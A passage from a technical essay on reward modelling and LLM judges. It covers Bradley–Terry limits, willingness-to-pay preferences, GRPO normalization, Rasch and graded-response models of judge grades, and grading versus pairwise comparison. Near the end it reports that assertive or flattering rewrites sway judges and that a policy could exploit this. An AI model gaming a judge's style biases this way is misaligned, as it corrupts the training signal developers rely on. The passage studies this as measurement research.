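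### Why win rates don't fill the gap

The Bradley–Terry model turns win rates from noisy comparisons into distances, but these distances don't recover the strength of a preference, because a win rate doesn't measure how much is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum object that a typo and dangerous medical advice can both lose nearly every comparison.

Most preference datasets don't contain win rates, since they have only one comparison for each pair. A reward model has to infer the rates from similar pairs. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues argue in *ResponseRank* (2025) that this works to some extent, because a neural network tends to give similar answers similar values. In their simulations, where the true values were known, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model learned something about the sizes of the differences, but less than a model that also used simulated response times, on the assumption that people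 decide faster when their preference is stronger.

Even exact win rates may not show how much a prompt matters. Zhao and colleagues consider raters who choose each answer with probability proportional to its value. If one prompt has answers worth 3 and 1, and another has answers worth 300 and 100, the better answer wins 75 per cent of comparisons on both. The win rates determine the ratio of values within each prompt but don't show which prompt has a hundred times more at stake. With such raters, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

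Asking a few direct questions about values makes up for most of what is lost by using rankings alone. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from research on elections showing that the worst-case factor can stay below a constant even when the number of these questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest flagging especially poor answers or asking how strong a particular preference is.

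### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters directly about the strength of their preferences. The raters chose the better of two answers and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one, an amount economists call willingness to pay. Five raters gave over 25,000 such judgments on conversations from two public datasets, and reported that naming an amount took them 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. In one pair with a high amount (6.34 after rescaling), the question was about common data structures and the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message.

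A modified version of DPO uses the amounts by training the difference between the policy's implied rewards for two answers to match the stated amount, with a squared penalty for any mismatch. On held-out pairs, this version predicted the amounts with a squared error 55.92 per cent lower than ordinary DPO. The amounts are therefore not just noise, and training on choices alone did not recover them. But ordinary DPO was at a disadvantage because it never trained on the amounts, and predictable amounts are not necessarily good measures of quality.

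A weaker argument against the Bradley–Terry model is that it implies a logistic distribution of differences between answers, whereas the real distribution is more sharply peaked. But the model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers. It doesn't predict how large the differences are across different pairs.

The most relevant experiment tested whether amounts can be added up. Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of small "models" that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could compare them as wholes. Across 401 cases, training on amounts put more weight on the model that the rater preferred, or was indifferent about, 90.3 per cent of the time. Training on choices alone did so 83.3 per cent of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 per cent. An interval scale needs this kind of evidence, because a prediction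 from sums depends on the spacing between amounts. The results are slightly flattering, since Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results.

They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. In a simulation where a reward model supplied the "true" values, training on distances gave a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO. That version received exact distances, which no human rater can provide. With the human judgments, the results were closer:

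| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

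The pattern fits the theory that training on amounts gives up some style and gains some substance. But several of these differences are only two or three points, and Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for them. The results also vary a lot with $\beta$, the strength of the pull towards the reference model. At $\beta = 0.01$ the first row becomes 50 against 65 per cent, and at 0.25 both versions score 34 per cent. The importance weights are also grades from 1 to 10 by a language model, so that row relies on numbers that may not be interval-scale.

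### Whether a dollar is a fixed unit

Whitfill and Slocum assume that five dollars are always worth exactly five times as much as one dollar, which is reasonable for small amounts and a single rater. But the prices may not measure what the developer wants, which is what the theorem is about. They come from five people, hired at about $15 an hour, who judged improvements to other people's conversations. A rater might pay far less for a stranger to get correct medical advice than that advice is worth to the stranger or the developer.

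The raters also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared stated with actual payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35. If everyone overstated every amount by 35 per cent, only the unit would change, which would be harmless. But the ratios in that analysis have a long upper tail. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), an analysis of 77 studies, also finds more overstatement for more valuable products. Overstatement that grows with value stretches large distances more than small ones. If people inflate a true $1 to $1.20 and a true $5 to $8, the second improvement looks almost seven times as valuable as the first instead of five. The size of the distortion for chatbot answers is unknown,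 since they differ from consumer goods.

Raters also differ in how freely they name large sums. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, and justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem requires the same constant for all prompts, and theirs varies by rater. If one rater gets mostly medical questions and another mostly small talk, the first rater's amounts vary more because more is at stake, and the division removes that difference. Dividing this way is safe only if every rater gets a similar mix of prompts. Pooling the amounts also assumes that raters broadly agree, and on a small shared set they agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

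The method has a further problem when the judge is a language model, because the model has no money to give up. Any amount it states is just another grade until someone checks it against the model's choices.

### Usually better, occasionally disastrous

Rankings can mislead even on a single prompt if outcomes are random. In Yu's example, one option always yields 0 and another yields 1 with 90 per cent probability and −20 otherwise, so the second option's average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The second option still wins nine comparisons out of ten, so an update based on comparisons moves towards it.

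GRPO can also favor an option that usually wins but has a lower average reward, even though it takes into account how much an option loses by. Yu tested it on a simple task with random rewards and five options, including one like this. With groups of eight, standard GRPO chose that option in all 20 runs, as did the comparison method. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation led to the right choice in all 20. But when Yu multiplied the rewards by 1,000 in another task, this method found the best option in only 14 of 20 runs, while GRPO and the comparison method found it every time.

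For example, in a group with four safe and four risky answers, two times out of three no risky answer ends in a loss. The risky answers then get advantages of 1 and the safe ones get −1. If one loss occurs, the standard deviation rises to 6.8, so the losing answer's advantage is only −2.64, although the loss is 20 times as large as a win. The other risky answers still get 0.46, more than the safe ones at 0.31. Averaged over all possible numbers of losses, a risky answer's advantage is 0.54 with division by the standard deviation and −0.55 without it. In a very large group, the standard deviation would hardly change from one group to the next, and dividing by it would not cause this problem.

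Larger groups don't help if all the answers depend on the same random event. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that disturbing a gene has a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.29 on average. Without that division, the difference was 0.04. When a policy already tends to predict a confident yes, its rewards vary more when the outcome is no. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, and the policy becomes even more confident. The forecasting system *AlphaBet* (2026) omits the division and cites this result.

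A judge grades finished answers, whose quality is already fixed, but training also reinforces the habits that produce them. Quoting drug doses from memory may usually produce a slightly better answer than telling the user to check the label, and occasionally a dangerous one. Suppose these answers have the same values as Yu's two options. On a scale from 1 to 10, the most cautious whole-number grades a judge can give are 9 for the safe answer, 10 for the correct dose and 1 for the dangerous dose. With one dangerous dose in ten, quoting from memory averages 9.1 and earns more than the safe answer. The safe answer would earn more only if the loss from a dangerous dose were over nine times the gain from a correct one, and whole-number grades on this scale allow at most eight times. A developer who worries about rare disasters therefore needs a separate penalty or a wider scale.

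### Steps within a prompt and units across prompts

Grades can fail to be an interval scale in two ways. The steps between grades may be uneven within one prompt, as when a 1 understates how bad a dangerous answer is, or a grade point may be worth more on one prompt than on another. The medical example involves only the second problem. Each prompt has two answers and therefore only one step, so we need to know only how that step compares with the steps on other prompts.

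With three or more different grades in a group, standard GRPO needs equal steps between grades within the prompt. It neither needs nor can use a unit shared across prompts, because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Two medical answers graded 2 and 9 therefore get the same advantages as two essays graded 8 and 9. Standard GRPO would repeat the mistake in the medical example even if the judge's grades were perfect.

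Dr. GRPO preserves the difference between a seven-point gap and a one-point gap, so a point has to mean the same on medical questions as on essays. The length of the scale is again a limit, because the largest possible gap is nine points and ten one-point improvements in style would outweigh it. With Whitfill and Slocum's values, it would take more than 500 such improvements to do so. A developer could give medical prompts extra weight, but under standard GRPO that would also magnify trivial differences between two safe medical answers.

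Pointwise grading doesn't guarantee that scores on different prompts share a common unit. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar point about reward models. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, any comparison of values between the two "is not grounded". One remedy is to have the judge rank *improvements* by size, including improvements on different prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine values up to a linear change without anyone having to assign a number.

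Some uses of grades also require a common zero point across prompts. Reinforcement learning removes each prompt's zero point by subtracting the group mean, but a developer who keeps the best 30 per cent of answers from a large pool compares grades across prompts directly. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models for this kind of selection, and the models that ranked answers within prompts most accurately did not select the best set. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 grade answers from a dataset in which average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet about half of the variation in the two judges' grades was between prompts. On a second dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts, subtracting each prompt's typical grade made the selected answers less helpful, by 0.10 and 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The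 judges' typical grade for a prompt therefore reflects some real differences in quality, but also many differences that don't appear in human ratings.

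## What statistical models reveal about judges' grades

A judge's grades can be too high or too low for a whole prompt, and the steps between grades can be uneven. We can estimate how uneven the steps are from how grades for the same answer vary, though we can't see it in the grades themselves. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have models for making such estimates, and several 2026 papers apply them to language models.

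### Cutting a line into grades

The graded-response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, uses thresholds in the same way as the ordered-probit model for film ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive it by treating the judge's impression of an answer as the answer's quality plus random noise. If the noise follows a logistic curve instead of a normal one, then

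$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the answer's quality. The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the judge gives grade $k$ or higher half the time. The discrimination $\alpha$ describes how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones, so a large $\alpha$ means little noise.

Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 5 and has thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0 and 2.5:

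| Grade | Range of quality | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below −2 | No lower limit |
| 2 | −2 to −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Above 2.5 | No upper limit |

Without noise, answers with qualities of −0.6 and 0.1 would get grades of 2 and 4, so their rewards in a GRPO update would differ by two points. Answers with qualities of 0.1 and 2.4 are more than three times as far apart, but both would get a 4, so their rewards would be equal.

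To estimate the thresholds, we can use the log odds of getting at least grade $k$, which the formula gives as $\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)$. If we subtract the log odds for one threshold from those for the threshold below it, the quality $\theta$ cancels, leaving $\alpha$ times the width of the grade between them.

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and the judge grades an answer of quality 0 many times. The answer gets at least a 3 in 73 per cent of gradings, at least a 4 in 50 per cent, and a 5 in 0.7 per cent. The log odds are 1, 0 and −5, with gaps of 1 and 5, so grade 4 is five times as wide as grade 3. A better answer would have higher log odds at every threshold, but the gaps would be the same.

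This works only if the grades vary. They hardly vary at temperature zero, so researchers have to introduce variation another way, such as by using several judges or slightly different prompts.

Grades can bunch because one grade covers a wide range of quality or because the answers are similar, so counting how often a judge uses each grade doesn't show whether its thresholds are evenly spaced. The judge in the example would give about half of the answers a 4 if their qualities followed a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But a judge with evenly spaced thresholds would also give mostly 4s if most of the answers were about equally good. Similar answers can't fully explain the bunching that Licht and colleagues found, since human comparisons gave a different distribution. *The signal is the ceiling* attributes the bunching to asking a language model for a number directly, rather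 than to any particular model or prompt.

### Strict judges and hard criteria

With several judges and several criteria, we also need to know who is strict and which criteria are hard to satisfy. The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, adds a term for each:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{grade} = k)}{P(\text{grade} = k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_c - s_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that judge $j$ gives answer $i$ the grade $k$ rather than the grade just below it on criterion $c$. These odds rise with the answer's quality $\theta_i$ and fall with the criterion's difficulty $\delta_c$ and the judge's severity $s_j$. The threshold $\tau_k$ measures how hard it is to reach grade $k$ from the grade below. If one judge's severity is 1 unit higher than another's, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring grades are 37 per cent as large.

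The Rasch model has no discrimination parameter, so it assumes that all judges and criteria distinguish levels of quality equally well. Each of its thresholds is the quality at which two neighbouring grades are equally likely, so the thresholds can be out of order. Suppose the threshold between 2 and 3 is at 1 and the one between 3 and 4 is at −1. A 3 is more likely than a 2 only for qualities above 1, and more likely than a 4 only for qualities below −1, so it is never the most likely grade. The judge doesn't use the 3 as a proper step between 2 and 4, but it hasn't ranked anything backwards, because the average grade still rises with quality.

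If every judge grades every answer on every criterion, the fitted qualities have the same order as the average grades, because the likelihood of a given quality depends on the grades only through their sum. Fitting the model therefore changes only the spacing between answers.

Severity can also affect the spacing between grades, even when a stricter judge's thresholds are all higher by the same amount. For example, without noise, the judge in the table gives answers with qualities of −1.25, −0.25 and 1.25 grades of 2, 3 and 4. A judge whose thresholds are all 1 unit higher, at −1, 0.5, 1 and 3.5, gives them 1, 2 and 4. GRPO's advantage for the middle answer falls from 0 to −0.27. Subtracting the group mean removes a difference that is the same for every grade, but when thresholds are unevenly spaced, a constant difference in severity can lower some grades more than others.

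### Scales built from models and from people

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten survey questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. The questions range from how respectful a comment is to whether it calls for mass killing, and nine of them have five response options. The models judged comments written by people rather than answers written by other models, but the statistical questions are the same.

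Sachdeva and Boudol compared a scale of hatefulness they built from the models' ratings with one built from human ratings. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but rank correlation ignores distances, and the spacing agreed less well. The questions about respect, attacks and insults were about equally far apart on both scales, while those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. A comment apparently has to be more extreme for the models to rate it as calling for killing than for people to do so.

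The thresholds were in the right order for the questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacks, but not generally for those about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement). Judges can therefore agree even if some of their response options don't work as successive steps on a scale. One reason for the disorder may be that few comments call for mass killing, so the middle options are rarely needed. The usual remedy is to merge options, and the original survey's genocide question had already been cut from five options to two because of similar trouble with human raters.

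The match between models and people was much weaker for news summaries. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to the grades of 17 small open-weight judges and another to those of eight people. Both groups had graded the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The judges' scale was more precise, with a reliability of 0.948 against 0.859, but the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37, so a precise scale can still measure something other than what people mean by quality. With only the seven largest judges and the three human experts, the rank correlation rose to 0.69.

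Cong and colleagues use the same thresholds for every judge, which is common in Rasch models. Judges can then differ in severity, but if a 3 covered a narrow range of quality for one judge and a wide range for another, the fit would blend the two. A developer who wants to know how a particular judge's grades are spaced has to fit separate thresholds for that judge.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* proposes a many-facet model for leaderboards. It estimates a quality for each language model instead of each answer, and the thresholds need not be equally spaced. It fits grades and pairwise comparisons together, assuming that both reflect the same underlying ability. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with grades and comparisons by GPT-4, it estimates that language models from the judge's own family get a bonus of 0.41 in log odds, which raises the chance of winning an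 even match from 50 to 60 per cent. The corrected ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so the two disagree on about one pair of language models in ten. The paper doesn't report the fitted thresholds, so it doesn't show how unevenly GPT-4's grades are spaced.

### Noise, severity and spacing

Random noise is the easiest of the three faults to measure, because we only have to have the judge grade the same answers again. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, generated eight answers to each with a small model, and had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge grade every answer 16 times from 1 to 10. They measured agreement between the 16 gradings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every grading ranks the eight answers the same way and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median W was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two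 gradings of the same eight answers, ignoring a correction for ties.

For some answers, the 16 grades had a standard deviation of up to about 4.5 points, roughly the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 10. A standard deviation that large requires almost as many 1s as 10s. A typical answer's grades varied less.

Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9. W also depends on how different the answers are. The judge's average grades varied mainly between prompts, so the eight answers to one prompt often had similar averages, and a little noise can change their order. The same problem arises in GRPO, because its groups also consist of answers by one model to one prompt.

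Severity requires several judges or a human reference. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 essays written for practice for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Compared with the human scores, the most lenient judge was 30 points too high on average and the strictest 189 points too low. Yet all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, because a correlation doesn't change if a judge takes 189 points off every essay. Sunkavalli then divided the variation in grades by its source:

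| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their prompts | 60.2% |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| A judge's lasting disagreement about a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Random noise between repeated gradings | 7.8% |
| Severity that depends on the prompt | 1.0% |

Averaging repeated gradings reduces only the noise. Four gradings halve its standard deviation, but a judge that is 189 points too strict remains so no matter how many gradings we average. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO removes most of the severity if one judge grades the whole group. If a developer splits a group's answers among several judges to save time, an answer can get a positive advantage merely because a lenient judge graded it.

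The table has no separate row for unequal spacing between grades. If judges space their grades differently, some of the effect appears as lasting disagreement about particular essays, mixed with ordinary differences in taste. If all the judges share the same uneven spacing, the effect counts as part of the differences between essays and can't be detected from the table.

Sunkavalli did find some evidence about spacing relative to human scores, in four sets of English essays with two trained raters each. In two sets, all 11 judges became stricter relative to the human raters as the essays got better, so their grades compressed the differences between essays. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Spacing therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the judge.

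Correcting the spacing of a judge's grades takes more data than correcting its severity. With 100 human-scored Brazilian essays for calibration, adding a constant to each judge's grades reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points, and an affine correction, which also rescales the grades, reduced it to 154. Replacing each grade with the human score at the same percentile reduced it only to 178. This method can in principle correct any uneven spacing, but it requires estimating so many values that it overfitted the 100 essays.

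Averaging many noisy grades can distinguish good answers from very good ones that a judge without noise would grade the same. In the earlier example, a judge without noise gives a 4 to answers with qualities of 0.1 and 2.4. With $\alpha = 2$, their average grades would be about 3.3 and 4.4. Noise sometimes pushes an answer across a nearby threshold, so its average grade depends on where it lies between thresholds. The spacing of the averages is still uneven.

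### Choosing the range of grades

Some developers hope to avoid these problems by choosing a better range of grades. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models and 12 graduate students grade the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average model and the average student with an intraclass correlation, which is lower when two sets of grades differ in level or in order. Agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 5, at 0.853, followed by 0.840 on the scale from 0 to 100 and 0.805 on the scale from 0 to 10.

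The range that gave the highest agreement with people depended on the task. It was 0 to 10 for the open-ended questions of MT-Bench and 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the 0-to-5 scale allowed more than six grades. Agreement with people shows that a judge's grades are equally spaced only if the people's grades are equally spaced too, and the evidence from human ratings gives no reason to assume they are.

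The consistency of each model's grades across ranges is more relevant to spacing. If a judge used the same underlying scale each time, its 0–5 and 0–10 grades would be equal once both were rescaled to 0–1. The judges came close to this for moral dilemmas, where the average agreement across the three ranges was 0.958. For MT-Bench it was only 0.740, and for the smallest judge 0.479. Some of the disagreement is noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1. Grading the items twice on the same scale would show how much.

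Choi and colleagues had seven judges grade how natural replies in a conversation sounded, on scales of three, five or seven grades and with several versions of the prompt containing typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Reliability, the share of variation in the estimated qualities that comes from differences between answers rather than from uncertainty, was between 0.57 and 0.87 with three grades and between 0.91 and 0.95 with five. Seven grades brought no consistent further gain. A very reliable judge's grades can still be uneven, with a 4 that covers a range of quality five times as wide as its 3.

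### Whether the fitted scale is an interval scale

The graded-response model seems to turn ordinal grades into an interval scale. Choi and colleagues show that an affine change to the qualities and thresholds leaves every probability unchanged if $\alpha$ changes to match. No other change of scale preserves the formula, so within the model the distances between qualities are fixed up to the choice of unit.

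But the data don't force us to use this formula. Replace each quality $\theta$ by $u = e^\theta$ and each threshold $\beta_k$ by $b_k = e^{\beta_k}$. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \frac{u^\alpha}{u^\alpha + b_k^\alpha}$$

and gives exactly the same probability for every grade of every answer. In the example, the thresholds are now 0.14, 0.61, 1 and 12.2, and grade 4 is about 28 times as wide as grade 3 instead of five times. No number of additional gradings could show which version is right.

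We could even stretch the line so that all the thresholds are equally far apart. The fit would be just as good, but the noise would have to be larger around grade 3 and smaller around grade 4. The claim that grade 4 is five times as wide as grade 3 therefore depends on assuming that the noise is equally large everywhere. As in Thurstone's method, the widths are measured in units of noise.

Supporters of Rasch's approach reply that their formula is not an arbitrary choice of curve. Sachdeva and Boudol describe two commitments that separate it from other statistical models. The first is invariance, which means that a comparison between two answers should come out the same whichever judges and criteria we use. The second is that the data must fit the model. If they don't, researchers should fix the judges, the criteria or the idea of a single quality instead of looking for a formula that fits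 better.

Requiring that judges differ only by a constant narrows the choice of scale to $\theta$ and its affine transformations. Switching to a stricter judge lowers every answer by the same amount on the $\theta$ scale, but would lower some answers more than others on the scale with equally spaced thresholds. The requirement assumes the kind of additive structure that conjoint measurement tests for, and real judges can fail that test.

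Differences between answers on the $\theta$ scale don't depend on the judge, but that doesn't establish $\theta$ as the right interval scale, because ratios on the $u$ scale don't depend on the judge either. Switching to a stricter judge divides every quality on the $u$ scale by the same number, which leaves the ratios unchanged. Rasch wrote his original model with ratios. The choice between differences and ratios is a convention, but GRPO would compute different advantages from $u$ than from $\theta$.

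Joel Michell has pointed out that a measuring instrument can lose its interval scale by becoming more accurate, which he calls the Rasch paradox. If a judge became so precise that its grades contained no noise, the grades would show only which segment each answer belongs to, and the information about distances would disappear.

Language models also often fail to meet the Rasch school's own standard. Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments to test whether each model's severity was the same for every question, and found significant deviations in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. In a second test, on the larger set of 5,990 comments, severity also depended on which group a comment was about in 82 of 126 combinations. With that many comments, even small deviations can be significant, so some of these 82 may be too small to matter. Still, both tests show that a single severity per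 judge is an approximation.

The Rasch scale, like the Bradley–Terry scale, is best understood as an interval scale of how reliably judges tell answers apart. That reliability may not match how much the answers differ in value.

### Checking a judge's spacing

A developer can still learn a lot from these models, as long as the check includes some evidence from outside the grades. One way to do it is as follows:

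1. Collect about 200 answers by the policy, from poor to excellent, and have the judge grade each one 20 times with the prompt and temperature used in training. If the temperature is zero, make small changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as the typos and line breaks that Choi and colleagues used.
2. For each answer, calculate the log odds of getting at least each grade. The gap between neighbouring thresholds should be about the same for weak and strong answers. Twenty gradings give only rough percentages, so look for trends across many answers.
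3. Fit the graded-response model once with free thresholds and once with equally spaced ones, and see which version better predicts gradings that were not part of the fit. Grades that the judge hardly ever uses will have very uncertain thresholds.
4. Repeat the fit with a different curve for the noise, including a lopsided one. If the relative widths of the grades change a lot, they come from the choice of curve more than from the judge.
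5. Ask the judge, or preferably people who know the subject, which of two *improvements* is larger. The most useful cases are those where the grades and the fitted qualities disagree. In the example, the grades make the step from −0.6 to 0.1 larger than the step from 0.1 to 2.4, and the fitted qualities make it smaller.
6. Take some real training groups, replace the grades with the fitted qualities, and recalculate the advantages. If hardly any of them change much or switch sign, the uneven spacing has little effect on that training run.

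The result applies to only one version of the judge. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grading 20 fixed essays with both the old and new versions would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study. But this test measures only severity, and a new version can have different thresholds with the same average grade, so a developer who relies on the spacing should refit the statistical model for each new version.

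## Grading one answer or comparing two

If the steps between a judge's grades are uneven, a developer can have the judge compare answers instead. Comparisons only rank the answers, and estimating the distances between them requires a model of win rates, such as Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's. But the ranking may be more accurate than one based on grades.

The two formats don't always rank answers in the same order. In 2023 Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported inconsistencies between preferences inferred from ratings and those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators. In 2024 the dataset HelpSteer2-Preference added human comparisons of answers that people had already rated, so that developers could train reward models on either format using the same answers. More recent experiments had the same language model judge answers in both formats, and their results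 seem at first to conflict.

### Experiments that favour comparing

Yu collected 2,046 short descriptions of how simulated moon landings continued from some point onwards, in 279 groups. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, graded each description from 0 to 10, ranked whole groups, and compared pairs. The simulator's own reward supplied the true order. The table shows how often each format put two descriptions in that order, with a tie counted as half right:

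| Format | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each description | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Rank the whole group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Compare two descriptions | 65.2% | 66.0% |

The stronger judge was slightly better than the weaker one at ranking but slightly worse at grading. Its grades were polarized, with 731 descriptions getting a 9 and 274 getting a 0, so half of all pairs within a group had equal grades. Its rankings tied only 2.7 per cent of pairs.

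Ties account for most of the difference in accuracy between grading and ranking. If half of the pairs tie and each tie counts as half right, Flash's overall grading accuracy of 55.3 per cent means that it was right on about 61 per cent of the pairs where the grades differed. That is only five points below the accuracy of its rankings, although the pairs with different grades were probably easier.

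The accuracies look low partly because the simulator's reward is an imperfect standard. Both judges were almost always right when one lander crashed and the other didn't. They did much worse when the correct choice was a lander that "came to rest" over one that ran out of time. But in 76 per cent of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs with its engines firing slightly.

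In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a larger gap with GPT-5 as the judge and 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5 could give any grade from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both answers the same grade in 59.8 per cent of pairs. When it compared the same answers directly, it declared a tie in 3.9 per cent. Counting ties as half right, the grades agreed with the reference scores on 60.5 per cent of pairs, while the direct comparisons agreed on 80.6 per cent.

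The most informative pairs are the 3,662 where GPT-5 gave both answers the same grade although their reference scores differed. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. It could therefore distinguish many of these answers, but the grades didn't record the difference. Relabelling the grades can't recover that information, because two answers with the same grade will still share a grade after any relabelling.

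*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) found a similar pattern when GPT-4o judged how relevant documents were to a search query. When people had put one document in the top category and another in the bottom one, GPT-4o agreed with them 91 per cent of the time by comparing the two and 79 per cent by grading them. But for ranking whole search engines, grades matched the human results better than comparisons did on all three test collections. This may be because a grade of 0 marks a document as irrelevant, while a count of wins has no natural cut-off. If so, the advantage wouldn't carry over to GRPO, which doesn't need a cut-off.

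### Experiments that favour grading

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features mislead a judge. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, recorded which one each judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style without changing its facts. The judges, four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, then evaluated the pairs again. The rewritten answer overtook the other in about 35 per cent of cases when the judges compared the two directly, but in only 9 per cent when they graded each answer from 1 to 7.

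A second test used answers designed to be equally good. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked that the answers followed all of them. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. When grading answers individually, the judges gave equal grades in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. When comparing two answers, they declared a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

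A policy could exploit this weakness. When Tripathi and colleagues made the three lowest-ranked chatbots' answers more assertive, the chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on grades.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, in random order, and graded every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6 per cent of the comparisons went against the majority verdict for the pair, and for one pair 56 per cent did. Yet the average grades of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice "amplifies non-existent quality differences".

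The grades don't rule out real differences between the answers, however. They averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. For about three in ten pairs, a judge also gave the same verdict all 50 times. A judge that detected no difference would not do that when the order of the answers is random, although the difference may be in style rather than quality.

The grades were noisy too. Repeated grades for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between single grades for two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the noise is roughly normal, grading each answer once would rank the answer with the higher average first only 59 per cent of the time when the averages differ by 0.19, and 66 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.36. The comparisons were more stable, with 86 per cent of repeated verdicts matching the majority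 verdict.

### What happens to small differences

Judges of recorded speech offer a cleaner example, because researchers can change a single property of a recording. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed only the loudness of 80 synthesized sentences, raising it by 6 decibels. For all five judges that could compare two clips, the louder clip won between 54 and 62 per cent of comparisons. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave the louder and quieter clips identical grades, yet the louder clips won 59 per cent of its comparisons.

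When comparing two sentences with the same meaning, the judges also tended to prefer the fuller one. They chose it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for human listeners, but did not consistently grade it higher. When one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was told not to let length influence it, it still chose the fuller sentence 69.5 per cent of the time, down from 70.1 per cent.

These findings are consistent with those in favour of comparing, because coarse grades often miss small differences between answers, whether real or spurious, while forced choices amplify them. Suppose that each of a judge's grades covers one unit of quality. An assertive tone that makes an answer seem 0.2 units better changes the grade only if the answer was within 0.2 units of the next grade up, which is true in about a fifth of cases. In a comparison with an otherwise equal answer, the assertive one wins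 every time, apart from noise. An explanation that is actually 0.2 units better has the same effects.

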